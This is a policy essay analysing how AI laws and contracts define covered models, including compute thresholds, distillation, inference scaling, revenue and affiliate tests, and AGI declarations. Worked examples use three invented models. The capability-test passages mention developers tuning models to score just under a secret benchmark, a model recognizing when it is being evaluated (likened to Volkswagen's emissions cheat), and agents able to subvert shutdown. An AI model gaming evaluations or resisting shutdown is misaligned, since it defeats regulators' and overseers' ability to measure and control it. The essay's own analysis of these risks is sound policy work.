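On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on a list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The ministry said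 most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reported that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, although the list is still a draft.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US directive, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Weights of closed models above 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 23 listed technologies |
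| Foreign customer using the model online | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Open models | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt if already public; otherwise simplified licensing |
| When a developer could know | Before training | After release | Once the ministry publishes the list |

A Chinese company with a model on the restricted list needs a license to install it on a server in Singapore, but not to answer a Singapore customer's questions from a server in Hangzhou, although the customer gets the same answers. The January 2025 rule made about the same distinction, because both restrictions were meant to stop a foreign company from acquiring the technology. The June directive was meant to stop foreigners from using a model to break into computers, and for that purpose the location of the weights makes no difference.

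### Secrecy and notice

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that developers can't design a model to fall just short of a test they haven't seen. Suppose the test had 200 hacking tasks and covered any model that solved at least 120. A developer that knew this could train its model to fail a few tasks, or release it with a score of 119. Publishing the tasks would also show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA most, and may reveal security flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

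A capability test also covers dangerous models that a training-compute threshold would miss. The hypothetical efficient laboratory, which no American state law covers, could come under the order if its model were good enough at hacking. The NSA can also change its threshold quickly, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law.

This flexibility makes it harder for companies to plan. If a developer's own tests suggest that its model would solve between 100 and 140 of the 200 tasks, the developer cannot tell whether to expect a month or more of delay. Under a compute threshold, it would know before training began. A company inside the framework can ask officials, but they have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios, so the answer may come after the company has spent the money and promised the model to customers.

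Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry doesn't know the framework's thresholds, the models it covers or its trusted partners. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A small laboratory might not learn that the rules applied to it until an official called. It also has less public evidence to compare itself with, because the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

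Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have no way of finding out.

The arguments for secrecy justify hiding only the test questions and perhaps the pass mark. Medical boards keep their exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, the rules for sitting the exam and how to appeal. The government could likewise publish the kinds of skill it tests, how long a review can last, how it chooses trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a designation. This information would give almost no help to a developer trying to slip under the threshold.

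## How definitions can be avoided, and what drafters do about it

A secret benchmark like the NSA's makes it harder to design a model that falls just short of the threshold. Companies design products around published thresholds. After the US Commerce Department set performance thresholds for AI chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with links to other chips slow enough to stay within the rules. This was legal, and Commerce took a year to write thresholds that covered the A800. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, another chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market.

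Companies can also avoid a law by deciding that it doesn't cover them. New York City requires employers there to publish audits of automated hiring tools, a rule that Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have had such a tool, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

Most of the literature on avoiding AI compute thresholds discusses what developers could do rather than what they have done. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, model expansion and more compute at inference. It cites no developer that has used any of them for that purpose.

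All four are also ordinary engineering practices. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, points out that companies try to reduce their computing costs anyway, so a threshold only adds to an existing incentive. US tax law can disregard a transaction that has no substantial purpose apart from saving tax. A similar rule would do little here, because a cheaper training run always has a purpose besides avoiding the threshold.

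### Building on existing models

Drafters have mostly closed the fine-tuning gap. Biden's 2023 order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its 10^26 threshold, but the EU and the American states now add a developer's later training to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They based this on a formula in which a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Under that formula, a developer needs about 14.4 percent more compute to cut the error by 2 percent (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), which was the smallest improvement they could reliably tell from chance.

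Under Pistillo and Villalobos's rule, a developer could pretrain a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, add 1.2×10^25 of fine-tuning and pass 10^26 without being covered. Under the state laws, a developer at 9.9×10^25 would cross the threshold with a routine 2 percent update that hardly changes the model. The states' approach seems better, since the unnecessary burden is mostly paperwork. Fine-tuning aimed at a particular skill can also matter with much less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge research that found large gains from 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

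Distillation is harder to count because most of the compute behind the new model's ability went into training another model, the "teacher", which often belongs to a different company. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. This figure is rough because it rests partly on distilled models that are a tenth the size of their teachers but may be less capable. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. They concede that these experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

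The efficient laboratory from the earlier comparison trained its model with 3×10^25 FLOP for $42 million. Suppose that its teacher took 3×10^26 FLOP, and that a student also spent $140 distilling a small model from the same teacher:

| Rule, where the ordinary threshold is 10^26 | Laboratory's model | Student's model |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the model's own training | Not covered | Not covered |
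| Add the teacher's training compute | Covered | Covered |
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 for distilled models | Covered | Not covered |
| Cover distilled models that cost more than $5 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Let a regulator designate models by their abilities | Covered if the regulator acts | Almost certainly not covered |

The $5 million minimum would exempt the student. New York adopted it, then dropped the whole distillation clause. Even with a minimum, such a clause requires a developer to know whether its teacher was a frontier model, and leading companies keep their training compute secret. Web text also contains a lot of chatbot output, so nearly every new language model learns a little from stronger ones. An earlier Senate version of the New York bill covered only smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's. That would exclude most accidental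 distillation, but developers and regulators would have to compare the two models' abilities.

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lower thresholds for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. In experiments, this has saved 20 to 76 percent of training compute. Their proposal treats this technique as a loophole but not other efficient ones, such as the mixture-of-experts design that made DeepSeek's V3 cheap to train. A regulator would have to keep adding techniques to the list of loopholes.

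A capability backstop covers a model that performs like those above the threshold, whatever technique produced it. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with enough compute to expect performance similar to that of a 10^26-operation model in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. This wording would have adjusted automatically as training methods improved. At Epoch AI's central estimate of progress, it would now cover models trained with somewhat fewer than 10^25 operations. But developers would have been uncertain whether a model was covered, because they would have had to predict its benchmark results before training. Legislators replaced the wording with a count of operations and a minimum cost.

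The EU can designate models below its threshold, so a regulator makes the decision and developers don't have to make the prediction. This works only if officials have the staff and the will to use the power.

A recent U.S. House bill would make the problem worse. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, dated July 22, 2026, would let a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold.

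### How much training inference can replace

A developer can also get better answers from a model without further training by having it reason longer or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos rely on an estimate that Villalobos helped publish at Epoch AI in 2023. It suggests that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer might reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the general estimate holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 10^26.

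Later research supports a weaker claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems when inference compute is allocated well, but the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simple mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a scoring model picks one. In this analysis, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring is accurate and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

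These findings are consistent if the main requirement is a reliable way to recognize a good answer. A developer can generate a thousand computer programs and keep one that passes its tests, but nobody can check a business strategy or a diplomatic judgment that way.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) tested a combination of distillation and longer reasoning by comparing models trained on a teacher's worked reasoning with models fine-tuned to answer directly. On general multiple-choice questions, a direct-answer model with 7 billion parameters reached similar accuracy to a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long. They approached, and sometimes matched, the direct-answer models' efficiency only on reasoning problems with open-ended answers. Distilling worked reasoning into a small model is therefore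 not a general way to save compute.

Returns on inference compute also diminish. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern others had observed in experiments, that accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute. If a tenfold increase raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 65 percent, reaching 80 percent takes 10,000 times the original compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts similar diminishing returns if a developer can trade training compute for inference compute in equal proportions.

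Cost limits the practice further. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose an ordinary answer from the 10^24 model takes 10^14 FLOP, and one good enough to match the 10^26 model takes 10^17. About a billion such answers would use up the compute saved on training, and a popular chatbot can give that many within days. But at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a single answer costs about 14 cents. The inference gap is therefore small for mass-market products and much larger for rare, valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

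### Duties that take inference into account

In September 2026 Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none ties a duty to inference compute. Ansari did not cover the American state laws, but the definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which closely follows California's, also counts only training compute.

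Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to administer. The conversion rate differs from task to task, and customers as well as developers can decide how long a model reasons, so a company could no longer tell before training whether a law would apply. Regulators would also have to monitor far more models, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024.

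Ansari examines 20 mechanisms for controlling how models are used, such as monitoring requests and verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy than recording training runs does. A cloud company can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for months much more easily than it can interpret millions of small requests.

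A less burdensome remedy is to require developers to test models using large amounts of computation at inference. The earlier print of New York's bill required a developer's testing procedure to assess whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such requirement. Restoring it would make developers look for abilities that appear only when a model uses more computation on each answer. It would not help with models below the training threshold, whose developers wouldn't have to run the tests.

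### Company tests

The revenue tests in the American state laws use figures from the previous calendar year. Without any evasion, a laboratory that earned $30 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would have only the basic duties throughout 2027, while its models were spreading fastest. A company with revenue near $500 million in December would also have a reason to delay a large sale until January.

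Obernolte's bill uses a rolling 36-month period, recalculated on the first day of each month. A company would be a "large frontier developer" if it had trained a frontier model, had more than $50 million in revenue over that period and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At constant rates, the well-funded laboratory in the earlier example would have $60 million in revenue and $3.6 billion in spending over three years. It would therefore have the heavier duties, which the state laws reserve for companies with far more revenue. The rolling period makes it harder to avoid these duties by postponing a sale, but a company that had mostly left the AI business could remain covered for years. A laboratory that sold nothing would avoid the large-developer duties, however much it spent.

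The bill counts spending regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts or tax returns. Otherwise two laboratories with identical budgets could get different results because one recorded its training costs at once and the other spread them over several years.

Affiliate rules stop a company from splitting into subsidiaries to stay under a threshold, but they depend on careful wording. New York's definition of an affiliate covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The U.S. House of Representatives bill refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject such an odd result, but adding "directly or" would remove the doubt. New York does not define "control", so it is unclear whether a laboratory would have to count the revenue of an investor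 with a large minority stake.

Affiliate rules also bring in companies whose main business has nothing to do with AI. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, an article critical of California's small-developer exemption, notes that the threshold counts company-wide revenue, not just AI revenue. If drafters counted only AI revenue, though, companies would have to estimate how much of the price of a phone or a search advertisement came from its AI features, and they would have a reason to understate that share.

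The earlier New York print also required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged the group to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate the recovery of penalties. A test of purpose works better here than it does for training methods, because a company rarely has an engineering reason to put a model in a subsidiary with no money. But the rule only determined who would pay a penalty and did not change which companies the law covered.

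The amended act instead requires privately held large developers to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which should help officials trace affiliates. But only companies that count as large have to file, so a company that wrongly treats itself as small won't appear in the filings.

### Capability tests

A test result depends on which tasks the testers choose, which version of the model they test and how hard they try. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. No law or contract depended on the ranking, but one that did would have needed to specify which version counted.

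Testing effort is harder to write into a rule. "Elicitation" is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, extra tools or more time. A developer trying to avoid new duties may neglect it, so a low score may reflect poor testing more than the model's ability. The model can also distort the result, and OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

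Regulators have dealt with other products that behave differently when tested. In 2015, American authorities exposed that Volkswagen had programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The EU later added tests on ordinary roads, where varying conditions make a test harder for a car to recognize. Regulators could similarly examine how an AI model behaves in real use, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

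Outside testers reduce a developer's influence over the result, provided that they don't depend on the developer. Obernolte's bill would have the Commerce Department license organizations to assess how very large developers manage catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to show that it is independent of the industry. It could lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. The bill doesn't list excessive strictness as a ground for losing a license, so assessors would have more to fear from missing a danger than from exaggerating one. These assessors would not decide which models the law covers, but a drafter could use the same design for a capability trigger. The drawback is a small pool of candidates, since many of the people able to do the work have worked for AI companies.

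An undisclosed test can also be unfair if one party has seen it. Epoch AI kept the FrontierMath problems unpublished but acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the questions and answers. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but a rival bound by a contract that used FrontierMath would have had good reason to object. The contract would need to keep the questions secret and forbid either party from funding the test or seeing it in advance.

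### Declarations

A party may declare AGI too early if it gains from the declaration, or never declare it if it loses. Under the October 2025 terms with Microsoft, OpenAI had reasons to declare early and reasons to hold off, since a declaration could have ended its payments but would also have freed Microsoft from the compute thresholds. OpenAI never declared AGI, so both risks remained theoretical in that contract.

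A neutral panel fixes only part of this. It can reject an early declaration of AGI, but it can't correct a missing one unless either party can bring the question to it. The contract also has to give the panel access to unreleased models and set a deadline for its decision, or the party that benefits from delay can withhold evidence. The rule for ties also matters, because if a tie means that AGI has not arrived, the party that wants the existing terms to continue needs to persuade only half the panel.

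A fixed date, like those in the April 2026 terms, avoids arguments over what counts as AGI, but it defeats the purpose of an AGI clause because the rights expire on that date even if AGI is still far off.

A contract can end payments when a panel verifies AGI or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If payments were $4 billion a year and the fixed date were the end of 2030, a panel that wrongly verified AGI in January 2026 would cost the recipient $20 billion. The same mistake in January 2030 would cost $4 billion, so both sides would have less reason to fight over the definition as the date approached.

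## Three models tested against the same definitions

Suppose three invented models are about to go on sale in the EU, the United States and South Korea:

- Model A is a closed language model that a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. Its agents finish software tasks that take a person a working day.
- Model B comes from a start-up with $60 million in revenue, which distilled it from A using 8×10^24 FLOP of training. It scores close to A on most tests.
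- Model C is an open model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP and clearly weaker than A and B. A bank fine-tunes a private copy with another 10^24 FLOP and uses it to assess loan applications.

In the table, "undecidable" means that these facts and the published wording don't settle the answer, because the wording has two reasonable readings or the deciding fact is secret. The last column shows whether the bank's changes bring its copy, or the bank itself, under the rule.

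| Definition | A | B | C, as released | C, as the bank changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU, systemic risk | Covered | Undecidable | Covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | Undecidable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
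| June 2026 order, covered frontier model | Undecidable | Undecidable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban Act, superintelligence (September 3 summary) | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Ban Act, pause at 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Undecidable |
| OpenAI charter's wording, AGI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The distilled model

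Model B can do nearly everything A can, but the state laws and South Korea's rules don't cover it because they all start at 10^26 FLOP, and B's training took 8 percent of that. The first text of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, would have made B a frontier model. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, B's training cost about $11 million, more than the $5 million minimum for distilled models. The start-up would still have had no duties, because it had spent far less than $100 million on training.

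B's own training is 20 percent short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, so A's 3×10^26 FLOP doesn't count toward B. But they include the compute used to generate training text that isn't public, and the start-up got some of its text by having A write it. Suppose A uses a trillion parameters for each token. Writing a token then takes about 2×10^12 FLOP, and B would reach the threshold once A had written a trillion tokens for it:

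*8×10^24 + (10^12 tokens × 2×10^12 FLOP) = 10^25 FLOP*

Discarded text also counts, so if the start-up kept one answer in ten, B would reach the threshold with only 100 billion tokens of useful text. The start-up would have to guess A's size to calculate this. Even without the synthetic text, the permitted 30 percent error could put B's true figure just above the threshold.

B could also enter the upper tier through its abilities, since the Act puts a model there once it matches the most advanced ones. The start-up would then have the heavier duties but would not have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or if it heavily modifies a model already in the upper tier.

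Whether B matches the most advanced models depends on how A now compares with them. By Faisal's figures, the best models in November could finish tasks about five times as long as A's, which puts A about eight months behind. In March, B would have been close to the best models. By December, B is close to A but several other models have overtaken A, so the start-up has a fair argument that B belongs in the lower tier.

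The June order is more likely to treat A and B alike, because its test measures hacking ability and doesn't depend on compute. The results could still differ, because two models with similar overall scores can differ a great deal at breaking into computers. Outsiders also don't know the threshold.

### The open model and the bank

C is weaker than B, but C's developer has the EU's heaviest duties, while B's developer may have only the basic ones. Releasing C for free doesn't remove the heavier duties, because the open-source exemptions don't apply to the upper tier. C's developer has no duties in California or New York, because C used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model there.

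The bank becomes a provider in the EU only if its changes used more than a third of C's original training compute:

*5×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7×10^25 FLOP needed, against 10^24 FLOP used*

The bank used about 6 percent of the amount needed to become a provider. At the same chip price, its fine-tuning cost around $1.4 million, and reaching the threshold would have cost about $23 million. Using the model only internally would not exempt it, since loan decisions almost certainly affect people's rights.

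This answer depends on the bank knowing, or being able to estimate, how much compute C's developer used. If it can't, a fallback limit of 3.3×10^24 FLOP applies while C is in the upper tier, and the bank is still below it. But if C's developer persuaded the Commission that C is too far behind the best models to pose a systemic risk, the limit would fall to 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The bank's fine-tuning would then be thirty times the limit, making the bank a provider, though only with the light duties of a company that modifies an ordinary model.

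California's wording has a different gap. If C's developer had used 9.95×10^25 FLOP, the bank's extra 10^24 would bring the total to just over 10^26, and the bank's copy would arguably be a frontier model. But under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Neither company would meet that condition, so the law would cover the model but impose no duties on anyone.

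The Ban Act's pause would apply to C as released, because of its compute. The published descriptions don't make clear whether a bank that adjusts a finished model is developing an advanced system. If it is, the bank's engineers could face prison for a $1.4 million project.

C is outside the June order's framework because, according to accounts given to Axios, officials excluded open models and wanted state-of-the-art ones. The bank might still benefit from the order. The text published by the White House tells agencies to help organizations such as community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". If A passed the secret test, its skill at hacking could therefore lead to a small bank getting access to it.

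### The largest model

Model A is easy to classify under definitions that depend only on a numerical threshold. South Korea is an exception. A used three times the required compute, but according to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft safety notice combines a threshold of "generally" 10^26 FLOP with risk-based criteria. A developer's first report is due three months after "confirmation", which suggests that the deadlines start when someone decides that the model qualifies. Jie reported that in January the government believed no model qualified.

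*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that very few models would ever meet the Korean criteria because the threshold is ten times the EU's. On compute alone that was a poor prediction, since Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, but the risk criteria may still make it come true. The article also gives the threshold in operations *per second*, which must be a mistake, because Cooley describes a cumulative total. A decree worded that way would cover no one, since reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

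The Ban Act's first definition of superintelligence doesn't clearly include or exclude any of the three models. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system qualifies if it matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Even C can probably translate, summarize and do arithmetic as well as most people, and a court could call that a broad range. Anyone can also download C and train it further, so a prosecutor would have less trouble proving that someone could "easily" modify C than proving the same of A, whose weights only one company holds. Reporters attributed different wording to the introduced bill, requiring a system to exceed people in most domains. Under that wording, C would almost certainly not qualify, while the result for A and B would still depend on which domains a court counted.

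The separate ban on precursor traits is a bigger problem for A's developer. Agents that can complete a day's worth of programming can do much of an AI laboratory's engineering, which a prosecutor could describe as greatly accelerating AI research. MeriTalk reported that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands, and an agent that works on a computer all day might well be able to do that if its developer set its permissions carelessly.

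From what is known about A, it doesn't meet the wording of OpenAI's charter. In the invented economy of 100 workers, software jobs accounted for 20 percent of all wages and exactly half of desk-job wages. A system that beat every programmer and nobody else would therefore fall short of "most" work by either measure, though only just by the second. A may not even beat every programmer. If "finishes day-long tasks" means that it succeeds half the time, the formula and the illustrative *β* of 0.6 used earlier imply that it can complete tasks of about 48 minutes with 80 percent reliability.

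### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Answers that flip |
|---|---|
| B's maker earns $6 billion instead of $60 million | None |
| A's developer gets the same ability from 9×10^25 FLOP | California and New York: covered to not covered. South Korea: undecidable to not covered |
| A's developer gets the same ability from 9×10^24 FLOP | The same three, plus EU systemic risk: covered to undecidable; Ban Act pause: covered to not covered |
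| The European Commission designates B | EU systemic risk: undecidable to covered |
| A's developer has a contract with the charter's wording, and its own board decides | AGI: not covered to covered, if the board declares it |

Multiplying B's revenue by a hundred would not change its status under the state laws, because the states apply their $500 million test only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations. It would change the EU's maximum fine for a mistake about synthetic text. At the start-up's present size, the maximum is €15 million, which is at least a quarter of a year's revenue. At $6 billion in revenue, it would be $180 million, but that is only 3 percent of revenue.

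More of the answers depend on A's training compute than on any other fact, and the compute needed to match A will fall as training methods improve. At Epoch AI's central estimate of that progress, a developer could match A with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 13 months, or after 8 to 22 months across Epoch AI's range. Matching A with less than 10^25 would become possible after a little over three years. A new model with A's abilities would by then be outside the state laws, the EU's presumption and the Ban Act's pause, unless someone had changed the thresholds. The June order might still cover it, since the NSA would test for the same hacking ability, though the agency could also have raised its threshold.

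Who decides matters only where the wording leaves room for judgment. Under terms like those of 2019, a board could look at A's day-long agents, decide that "work" means work done at a computer, and declare AGI. An independent panel with the same test results would probably refuse, because A's known skills cover only software.

The Commission could similarly settle B's position by designating it, and the heavier duties would begin when the start-up learned of the decision. If the start-up judged for itself, it would probably conclude that it had no such duties. In California, it makes no difference who decides for A, because an official and the company would both find that A is at about three times the threshold. It would matter for a model that passes 10^26 only if its synthetic text counts, because the company could leave the text out and the attorney general could include it.
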